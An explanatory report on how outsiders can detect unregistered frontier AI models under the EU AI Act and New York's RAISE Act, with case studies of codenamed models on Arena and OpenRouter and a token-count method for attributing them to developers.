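# Finding unregistered frontier AI models from public information

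## What an unregistered frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, and few companies have the money and hardware to train one. Some governments now require developers to report each such model to the authorities, as the European Union does, or to register themselves, as New York State does. An unregistered frontier model is one whose developer has not met such a requirement.

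The word "owed" makes that definition hard to apply, because a powerful model can be missing from every official record for lawful reasons. Its developer may earn too little to be covered, its training may have fallen just short of a threshold, the duty may not apply yet, or the authority may hold a notification that it does not publish. An outsider, meaning a researcher, journalist or regulator without inside access, cannot tell these cases from a breach without knowing who must declare what.

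### Why the laws count computation

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large number of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts.

The European Commission's guidance on general-purpose models associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of one billion parameters and a large dataset. The strictest European duties start at 100 times that amount (10^25 FLOP), and the American state laws start at 1,000 times that amount (10^26 FLOP). A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips working together would take under twelve days to reach 10^25 and about 116 days to reach 10^26.

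Legislators care about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is a proxy for that. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and the result depends on which test one picks, whereas a developer has to budget computation before training starts. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints in *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risks.

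The prediction becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations. The same recital therefore calls for adjusting the threshold regularly and using benchmarks alongside it. The European threshold also covers a poorly trained model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and misses an efficient one at 9 × 10^24, even if the efficient one is better at everything. European law partly corrects for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as equally risky. New York defines a frontier model by the number of operations and has no similar way to include a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable.

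### Who must declare what

The European Union's AI Act has the lower threshold and attaches its duty to the model. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", defined by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is the useful part of the test for an outsider because it is the only part with a number.

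The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". On a plain reading, a company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. The provider must include the information that shows the condition is met. It may also argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk.

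A provider that makes that argument must still notify the Commission. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class and the extra duties end once the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

A model's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name or trademark, wherever that company has its headquarters. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it first becomes available in the Union through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). It also counts certain models that a company uses only internally. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the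 original training compute. Publishing a model under a free and open-source licence removes some paperwork duties, but not for models with systemic risk. All of this is the Commission's interpretation, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so its absence from a European record would not yet show a breach.

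New York attaches its duty to the company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* works in three steps:

- A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
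- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year.

Only large developers must register. From 1 January, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has directed them to file by that day. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the filing portal opened on 10 November.

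Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the developer's identity and trading names, its main address and New York offices, its principal owners and three contacts, but not the name of any model. A company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. A registered company can therefore train more frontier models without any of them appearing in the register, so in New York "unregistered" describes a developer rather than a model.

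In New York, the duty tied to individual models is to publish information about them. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must put a transparency report on its website with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute, which determines whether the law applies, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a model is covered.

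California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same thresholds as New York's law but no register. According to The Paypers, it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours. The two states have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

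The state rules may not last in this form. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would regulate developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a 19 November summary reverses this, so more protective state laws would survive.

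Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, regardless of training compute. In 2023 and 2024, several researchers proposed registries of models. For example, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models in the United States.

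The differences between the EU and New York rules produce some unintuitive results. A company with two billion dollars in revenue that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it worldwide through an API must notify the European Commission, but New York's law does not apply to it. A start-up with 200 million dollars in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must also notify the Commission. New York requires it to provide a transparency report and incident reports, but not to register. If its revenue grows to 800 million dollars in one calendar year, it must register in the next. If it then trains a second model with the same amount of compute, it must notify the Commission again but does not need a new entry in the New York register.

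### The lists an outsider could check

Finding undeclared models means knowing which models have been declared. The AI Act seems to provide this information, since Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information.

At the end of November 2026 it was unconfirmed whether the Commission had published any such list, though the surrounding evidence suggests it had not. On 31 July, just before enforcement began, the Commission announced a list of more than 180 organisations. According to The Brussels Times's *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, these were signatories of a code on labelling AI-generated content, which is unrelated to systemic risk. On 29 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that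 supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the requests on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its agenda for the year. This is weak evidence because the change concerns secondary legislation on designation, not the list. A list could also be on an official page that the press didn't cover.

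A published list would end the search for any model on it, because the Commission would already know about that model. A model could be missing because the provider failed to notify the Commission, or because the Commission withheld the entry as confidential, accepted the provider's arguments against the classification, or had not updated the page. A model that the public knows only by a codename could also be listed under a name that nobody has yet connected to it.

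New York's law also provides for a public list of the large developers that have filed statements. Until the filing deadline of 1 January 2027, a company's absence from the list isn't evidence that it has failed to file on time. After that, the list will be a good way to check whether a company has filed, but for the reason already given, it won't include information about a registered company's models.

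Some outsiders will do better with documents that companies must publish themselves. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, must publish a summary of its training content, and anyone can see when the summary is missing. In August the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had taken no part in informal compliance talks. A missing summary is only indirect evidence about notification, because a company might have notified the Commission privately without publishing a summary, or published a summary without notifying the Commission.

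### Four kinds of undeclared model

The unregistered models an outsider might look for differ in what is already public about them. The table shows when omitting each kind from the record would breach a duty to declare it and when the omission is lawful.

| Kind | What the public sees | When it is undeclared | When its absence is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model without notification | The model and its developer's name | Training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the model is on the EU market, and the provider did not notify the Commission | It is below the threshold, the two weeks are still running, it was on the market before 2 August 2025, or it is not offered in the EU |
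| Anonymous model | The model under a codename, with the developer withheld | The developer behind the codename owed a notification or registration and made none | The developer has notified the Commission without saying so in public, or the model is small |
| Internal-only model | At most indirect traces, such as a remark in a paper or a job advertisement | The law reaches the internal use and the developer has not made the declaration it requires | The law does not reach the internal use, or the developer is on New York's register, which does not name models |
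| Model from a developer nobody is watching | Possibly a product, but nobody has thought to ask about its size | The developer crossed a threshold and declared nothing | In New York, revenue with affiliates is 500 million dollars or less, or the work is exempt academic research |

The kinds can overlap, since an anonymous model may well come from a developer nobody is watching.

When a company releases a model without notifying the Commission, nearly everything about the case is public except the model's training compute and what the Commission has on file. It is easy to accuse a company wrongly in this situation. For example, a company that released a large model in early 2025 and has told the Commission nothing may be fully within the law until August 2027.

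Developers often test a model anonymously, under a codename, before its official release, which raises the question of whether it has legally been deployed. Under New York's definition, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving third parties access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. A company with a codenamed model on a public comparison site could therefore argue that no transparency report is due yet. A large developer would still have to register, because it needs registration to develop a frontier model in the state at all. A codename does not obviously change anything in the EU either, where the Commission counts a model as placed on the market when it is first made available through an API.

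Models used only inside a company leave the least public evidence, and the law on them is the least settled. In New York, large developers must send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. An outsider who finds no mention of a company's internal models therefore can't tell whether DIGIT knows about them.

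An overlooked developer could be a firm that trains a large model for its own business, or a new company with more investment than revenue. New York's revenue condition excuses many such developers from registering. The state also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium there, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. European law has no revenue condition for notification, so even a developer with no sales must notify the European Commission once it trains a model past 10^25 FLOP for the EU market.

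### Five things to establish

An outsider who wants to claim that a particular model is unregistered has to establish five separate facts.

1. The model exists. A product that anyone can use settles this at once. For an internal-only model it may be the hardest point, since a planned model, an abandoned one and a finished one can leave similar traces.
2. Somebody in particular made it. Without a name there is nobody who owed a declaration, and no way to check revenue. The name also has to be the right legal one, because New York adds up the revenues of affiliates and European law looks to whoever puts its own name or trademark on the model.
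3. It crosses the threshold, which an outsider must usually estimate, since developers seldom publish the figure. A model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP is over the European line and under New York's. Models built on other models need extra care: the Commission has its one-third rule, while for New York the National Law Review advises only that fine-tuning and material modification "require closer assessment".
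4. The law reaches it. In the EU this turns on availability in the Union and on the transitional dates. In New York it turns on whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state, and on the exemptions.
5. The developer did not declare it. This is a negative, and the proof sits in the files of the authority. The two public lists can show that a developer or model has been declared. The European one, if it exists, cannot reliably show the reverse.

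The claim fails if any one of the five points is false. If an outsider is 80 per cent confident of each point, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent.

DIGIT and the AI Office can answer the fifth point by searching their own records, but only for names they have been given or have thought of. Outsiders can therefore help most with the first three points, by identifying a model and its developer and making a defensible estimate of its size. Anonymous models are the natural place to start, because the public already knows they exist but not who made them.

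## Anonymous models on leaderboards and API platforms

The platforms that carry codenamed models call them stealth models. Typically, one appears under a name such as Quasar Alpha, people try it for a few days, and then the company behind it claims it or takes it down.

Companies test models anonymously partly because a famous name colours people's judgement, so hiding it makes the test fairer. The mystery also brings free publicity, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* points out. A free model attracts prompts from people doing real work, which the company can study and sometimes train on. According to the technology outlet 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), Chinese companies also do it because foreign developers, who have heard of many of them but never used their products, are more likely to click on a mysterious free model than on an unfamiliar brand.

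### How blind votes become a rating

The best-known place to find codenamed models is the website Arena. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched it as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, and it later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals both models' names, but shows only a codename for an unreleased model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

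Arena can't just rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a rating and adjusts all the ratings until the win rates they predict fit the votes as closely as possible. Two models never have to meet for this to work, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. On the scale that chess players use, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

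P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, gives the same formula with e in place of 10 and rescales the result afterwards. Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64 per cent of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent.

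Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B and 640 prefer A. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points either way. A's true win rate is then probably between 61 and 67 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 78 to 123 rating points. That is enough to conclude that A is better, but not to determine its exact lead. Arena treats 1,000 votes as the minimum for a stable rating and usually collects more.

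This arithmetic doesn't require knowing who built A. If an unknown model beats a famous one 64 per cent of the time, it's very capable, at least at the things voters asked for. But the votes don't measure its training compute, which is the measure the laws use.

Arena does not publish its ratings of unreleased models. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena gives an unreleased model an anonymous label, collects votes, shares the rating privately with the company and then removes the model. If the company later releases the model, Arena lists its score under the official name, so the public sees the score only after learning who made the model.

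An outsider could keep a private tally of a model's wins, since the codename appears after each vote, but this is slow. Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected about 150 battles a day for three months in early 2025. It recorded 220 answers from enigma, a codenamed Google model, and 34 from flywheel, a codenamed Meta model. Even if they had judged every answer, the margin of error on a 64 per cent win rate would have been about 6 percentage points for enigma and 16 for flywheel, and the votes would have reflected one research team's taste.

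Other leaderboards do publish results for anonymous models. In April 2026, a video generator called HappyHorse appeared on the Video Arena of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and ranked first, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. Alibaba confirmed a few days later that it had built HappyHorse, 极客公园 reported. This is the clearest case of a public ranking showing a model's ability before outsiders knew who built it, although it measured only video generation.

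### How an API marketplace carries a codename

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and forwards each request to the company running the model. It listed its first anonymous model, Quasar Alpha, on 3 April 2025. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) described Quasar Alpha as a prerelease from "one of the model labs" that was free to use, with all prompts and answers logged.

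Under OpenRouter's current *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, from September 2026, users get free access to models in exchange for their data. The developer can ask OpenRouter to withhold its name from users, and either OpenRouter or the developer can withdraw the model without notice. Each listing must indicate whether the developer will train on the data. For example, the developer of Crouton Alpha, the only model on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page in early November 2026, may keep prompts but not train on them.

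OpenRouter is much better than Arena for identifying a model. Users can send the same prompt to an anonymous model and a known one, as often as the rate limits allow, and compare the token counts, error messages and answers. However, the terms forbid reverse engineering and prohibit users from "publicly disseminat[ing] confidential technical information regarding the performance" of these models. The agreement does not define that phrase. Researchers who publish what they find could lose access, since OpenRouter may suspend anyone it suspects of a breach.

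OpenRouter has no blind votes, so the evidence of capability is weaker. The public can see usage instead. Quasar Alpha was the most-used model for programming for several days in a row, according to *Quasar Alpha*, a post by the coding software company Kilo. But the model was free, and people use free models more.

The descriptions don't help much either. When Union Alpha appeared on 16 September 2026, OpenRouter advertised "frontier-level performance" but gave no benchmark scores, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. One user ran his own set of 157 tests, and Union Alpha passed 136, one fewer than a Qwen model he had run locally. Neither the advertisement nor the homemade test is strong evidence of the model's capabilities. Other users guessed that the developer was OpenAI or Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

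### The earlier codenames

Anonymous testing became widely known in April 2024, when a strong model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena and many users took it for an OpenAI model. OpenAI released GPT-4o about two weeks later, and one of its researchers said the company had tested a version on Chatbot Arena under a similar codename. LMSYS (2024) had already published rules for anonymous testing that spring, and the programmer Willison (2024) quoted them on his blog on 30 April.

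Quasar Alpha followed the same pattern a year later, but with stronger evidence of its origin. Kilo pointed out that the identifiers Quasar Alpha attached to its tool calls had the same format as OpenAI's. The model also accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. Together, these details suggested that it was an OpenAI model. On 14 April 2025, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that both models had been tests of the large version of GPT-4.1, and free access ended the same day.

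In February 2026, Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and Zhipu confirmed five days later that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. The table lists these and some later cases.

| Codename | First appeared | Developer and model | Time until the developer was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 11 days |
| Big Pickle | 18 November 2025 | Unknown | Still anonymous on 28 August 2026 |
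| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5 | 5 days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days |
| HappyHorse | April 2026 | Alibaba, HappyHorse | A few days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days |

The fullest count of anonymous model releases is in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher in Beijing. Using platform records and archived web pages, Xi found 20 releases in 2025 and 2026, on three distribution channels and from nine vendors, including OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Xiaomi and Zhipu. There may be more than nine vendors, because some of the 20 models have no known developer.

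Only some of these models are near the frontier. Andromeda Alpha was Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano 2 VL model, and OpenRouter's page describes Crouton Alpha as "lightweight". A codename is a reason to check a model's size, but it isn't evidence that the model is large enough for any law to cover.

### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha is an example of a plausible identification that was wrong. The model appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 with no developer named, and by the following Sunday its usage had passed 160 billion tokens, according to OpenRouter's statistics. Many developers concluded that it was an early version of DeepSeek V4, which Chinese media expected as soon as April. DeepSeek's previous models had set off a global fall in technology shares, so people were watching for the next one.

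Reuters tested the model and reported the clues, in Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*:

- **Size.** The profile page gave the model one trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) of up to a million tokens. Both matched the rumours about V4.
- **Knowledge cutoff.** The chatbot's answer was that its training data ended in May 2025, and DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same month.
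- **Language.** It described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese".
- **Reasoning style.** Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, called the pattern of its step-by-step reasoning "probably the strongest signal", because such habits are hard to disguise.

On 18 March Xiaomi, which makes smartphones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the Reuters report.

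The size clue was weak because it came from comparing two unmeasured figures, one on a profile page and one in press reports about an unreleased model. A million-token context window was not distinctive either, since Quasar Alpha had offered one a year earlier.

The cutoff came from the chatbots' own answers, and a model's answers about its training data can be wrong. Even if both answers were correct, two companies can easily stop collecting data in the same month. The language made a Chinese developer likely, but there are many Chinese developers.

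These clues would leave the DeepSeek theory at only even odds under assumptions that are invented but fairly generous to it. Suppose that seven Chinese companies could have built the model and each was equally likely to have done so, which gives DeepSeek odds of 1 to 6. Suppose also that a DeepSeek model would certainly have a May 2025 cutoff, and that a model from any other company would have a one in six chance of sharing it. The match then multiplies DeepSeek's odds by six, to 1 to 1.

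Reasoning style, which looks like the best clue to who built an anonymous model, may have misled people. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, used to work at DeepSeek and helped build its R1 model. Researchers can take their methods with them when they change employers, so a model's style may reflect the people who trained it, or the published work they relied on, rather than the company. This is speculation, as neither Xiaomi nor Reuters explained the resemblance. Xiaomi's earlier hiring and papers were better evidence of its ambitions.

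Before the announcement, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, correctly told Reuters that the model was probably not DeepSeek V4, citing differences in its architecture and how it handled tokens. He did not name Xiaomi. Ruling out a developer is easier than identifying the right one, because one solid mismatch can be enough to exclude a candidate, while many companies can share the same traits.

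A regulator relying on the mistaken popular theory would have sent its inquiry to DeepSeek, which could truthfully have said that the model wasn't its own.

### Private tests on Arena

The releases on OpenRouter are announced, but codenamed models appear in Arena battles without notice, and visitors cannot tell how many belong to one company. Singh and colleagues tried to find out. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they have a stake in the argument.

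Their script asked each model "Who are you?" and then a trivial question, such as the capital of England, so that the battle would end in a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings. By the paper's count, they traced 64 unreleased models to ten providers from the answers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard leading up to its Llama 4 release and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Another 14 codenames, including kiwi, maxwell and pineapple, remained unidentified.

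Asking models to identify themselves is a crude method. Most answers from a model called raspberry did not reveal its identity, and only three named Amazon. Some of Arena's own experimental routers answered that they were OpenAI or Google models, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. Developers have also become better at preventing models from revealing their identity. Xi reports that users tried about 300 times to make Ox Alpha identify itself and got no credible answer.

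Singh and colleagues complained mainly about fairness. A company that tests many variants privately can publish only the best score, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. The size of this effect is disputed. Their paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

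Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants differ in quality. At 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a company submitted 27 identical models, the luckiest would on average be rated about 22 points too high, which corresponds to a 53 per cent win rate. Singh and colleagues saw this kind of noise when they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models and got scores of 1052 and 1069. If the variants differ in quality, the best one can be much further ahead, but then part of its lead is real. Arena seems to be right that luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points.

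The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy, and Arena answers that its rules have been public since March 2024. Both are partly right, because LMSYS's 2024 rules described anonymous testing but did not mention that a company could test many variants at once. Arena promised to add this, and its 2026 policy includes it.

For finding undeclared models, the lack of a lasting record matters more than a few rating points. In 2024, LMSYS committed to publishing some data even from models that never reached the leaderboard, under the label "anonymous". But Singh and colleagues found that battles with private models appeared to be missing from the published datasets. Outsiders who were not collecting battles in March 2025 therefore have little chance of working out what Meta was testing.

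Codenames also make the number of models look larger than it is. Meta's 27 entries were variants tested before one release, and Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha were both GPT-4.1. Several variants from the same training run may count as a single model for notification purposes.

Even a model listed under its official name may differ from the one released. Meta's first Llama 4 entry on the public leaderboard was not the version that anyone could download. Meta had customised it to please human voters, according to a statement from the site that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena now requires companies that want a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

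### What a codename means for registration

The developers of all these models made them public themselves but hid their own names from users. That is a commercial choice, and it doesn't show whether they had declared the models to an authority. Xiaomi could have notified the European Commission long before 11 March without the public knowing. The Reuters reports on Hunter Alpha do not mention training compute or notification.

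The timing also doesn't show whether a model is unregistered. Most of the codenames in the table lasted less than two weeks, which is also the EU's time limit for notification, but that period normally starts before anyone can use the model. The developer of a large model that appears under a codename today should therefore usually have notified the EU already.

The platform is likely to know who the developer of an anonymous model is. OpenRouter's terms refer to contractual limits on what the anonymous companies may do with users' data, which suggests it has agreements with them. A developer who wanted to hide a model from the authorities would have little reason to put it on a public marketplace, so these cases probably make hidden models look easier to find than they are.

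In most of these cases, the developer identified the model within a week or two. Big Pickle is the exception. It has been available on OpenCode Zen, a service for programmers, since 18 November 2025, and Xi found it still anonymous on 28 August 2026. Xi gives this period as more than eight months, though the dates are slightly over nine months apart. Without an announcement, anyone who wants to know who built it has to work from the model's technical traces.

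## Identifying the developer from configuration and token counts

A company can release a model under a codename, but programmers cannot use the model without certain technical facts, such as how much text it accepts. The service has to publish these facts or return them with each answer. Some of them differ enough between companies to suggest who built a model. For Ox Alpha, they pointed to the right company three days before it identified itself.

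### What an API reveals besides its answers

OpenRouter's catalogue gives the same details about every model, including the anonymous ones. It had 422 entries in August 2026. The entry for Ox Alpha listed:

- a context window of 1,048,576 tokens
- a maximum answer length of 131,072 tokens
- text, images and video as accepted inputs
- step-by-step reasoning that users could not turn off, with maximum effort as the default
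- the optional settings a programmer could use, such as tool calling

Each of these is weak evidence by itself. The two large numbers are 2^20 and 2^17, and unrelated models often share them because powers of two are conventional sizes in computing. GPT-4.1's official context window of 1,047,576 tokens, exactly 1,000 short of 2^20, would have been a much better clue, but Xi found that the entry for its anonymous version, Quasar Alpha, listed the ordinary 1,048,576.

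The settings also depend on whoever runs the service, and they can change between a test and the official release. Polaris Alpha's entry gave a context window of 262,144 tokens, while OpenAI gives 400,000 for GPT-5.1, the model behind it. Ox Alpha's window grew from 1,048,576 to 1,310,720 tokens when it became GLM-5.3-Flash.

Error messages are another clue, because companies number and word them differently. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported that Ox Alpha returned the same error codes as Zhipu's GLM models and processed video in the same way as GLM-5V-Turbo, but it did not name the testers. Error codes come from the software around a model, so they are better evidence of who runs it than of who trained it.

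The most useful number is the count of tokens in the customer's prompt. Most APIs charge by the token, so a reply normally includes this count. The count depends on the tokenizer, which is harder to change than a setting in a catalogue.

### The token-count test

A tokenizer cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model reads. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a single Chinese character. The model learns what each token means during training, so a developer who replaces the tokenizer has to repeat much of that work. Successive models from one company therefore often share a tokenizer. Models from different companies often cut the same text into different numbers of tokens.

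An outsider can't simply compare two counts, because services usually put hidden text in front of the customer's prompt. This may include instructions to the model and markers that show where the customer's message begins. Suppose service A adds h_A hidden tokens, service B adds h_B, and both use the same tokenizer, which cuts the customer's text u into t(u) tokens. The counts they report are:

N_A(u) = h_A + t(u)

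N_B(u) = h_B + t(u)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

N_A(u) − N_B(u) = h_A − h_B

If the two services share a tokenizer, the customer's text adds the same number of tokens to both counts, so the difference between the counts must be the same for a three-word question and a long essay.

Xi measured Ox Alpha's counts while it was still anonymous and compared them with GLM-5.3-Flash's after Zhipu had released it:

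| Text | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Longer text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Longer text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Ox Alpha's hidden text was apparently 75 tokens longer. The extra tokens could hold a short instruction telling the model to keep to its codename, but this is a guess.

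The derivation assumes that the tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, that the service reports its token counts accurately, and that the hidden text stays the same and shares no token with the customer's text. Tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters, so without a fixed marker between the two texts, the last hidden characters and the customer's first ones could become a single token.

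If the difference varies, then the tokenizers differ, the hidden text changes between requests, or a service is altering its counts. The hidden text can change even when both services use the same model. For example, a service might add a longer hidden instruction to English prompts than to Chinese prompts, which would make the difference vary. Xi therefore goes too far in treating any of the three causes as enough to rule out a shared model.

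It is also unsafe to infer a shared tokenizer from a constant difference in token counts. A shared tokenizer guarantees a constant difference, but different tokenizers can also produce one on the texts tested. Suppose that two tokenizers both cut "Who are you?" into four tokens, but one cuts a rare chemical name into five and the other into seven. Anyone who tests only simple questions will get a constant difference and wrongly conclude that the tokenizers are the same. Testing more texts makes that mistake less likely, but the two could still disagree on an untested one.

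Short texts are particularly misleading because different tokenizers produce similar counts for them. If one tokenizer produces 5 per cent more tokens than another on average, the expected gap is ten tokens on a 200-token text but only half a token on a ten-token question. Counts are whole numbers, so the two tokenizers will often give the same count for the question.

### The audit of Ox Alpha

Xi examined Ox Alpha on 23 August 2026, three days after it appeared, using a protocol with four stages:

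1. Recover the model's catalogue entry as it stood at launch, using the Internet Archive's saved copies of web pages.
2. Compare those settings with the rest of the catalogue to find candidates.
3. Run the token-count test on the candidates, with long texts as well as short ones.
4. Check the result against the model's behaviour, such as how it handles images, errors and questions about recent events.

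The protocol puts behaviour last because a developer who wants to stay anonymous can train or instruct a model to disguise it. An auditor may identify only the model's family, or also its version, its variant (such as a smaller "flash" edition) and, rarely, the exact copy. The auditor may also answer "cannot attribute" instead of naming the least bad candidate.

Comparing settings shortened the list of candidates quickly:

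| Setting that has to match | Entries left |
|---|---|
| None | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Maximum answer of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Compulsory reasoning, maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Text, image and video input | 1 |

The unique match in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Xi lists the three entries left before that step as Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and one called glm-latest. GLM-5.3's entry did not include video, and GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet in the catalogue, so the one entry left at the end was almost certainly Ox Alpha's own. The last step had therefore removed the correct family.

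The useful result was the row above it, where the only entries apart from Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu. The audit did not depend on the final step, because the protocol uses the six-entry list for the token-count test and the accepted inputs as supporting evidence. But it did depend on the catalogue already having a similar Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, without which the settings would not have pointed to Zhipu.

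Recovering the settings at launch also mattered, because an auditor who compared Ox Alpha's entry with GLM-5.3-Flash's final window of 1,310,720 tokens would have immediately ruled out the right model.

Xi then ran the token-count test, which also showed that unrelated models can easily pass it on short prompts. The table gives the difference between Ox Alpha's token count and each model's.

| Compared with | Difference on short prompts | Difference across a set of 20 texts |
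|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short prompts, Step 3.7 Flash matched as well as GLM-5.3 did, with the same difference of 75. Only the wider set of texts separated them. Three other unrelated models, from the Ernie, MiMo and Qwen families, also failed to match. The absence of false matches among six unrelated models is encouraging, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

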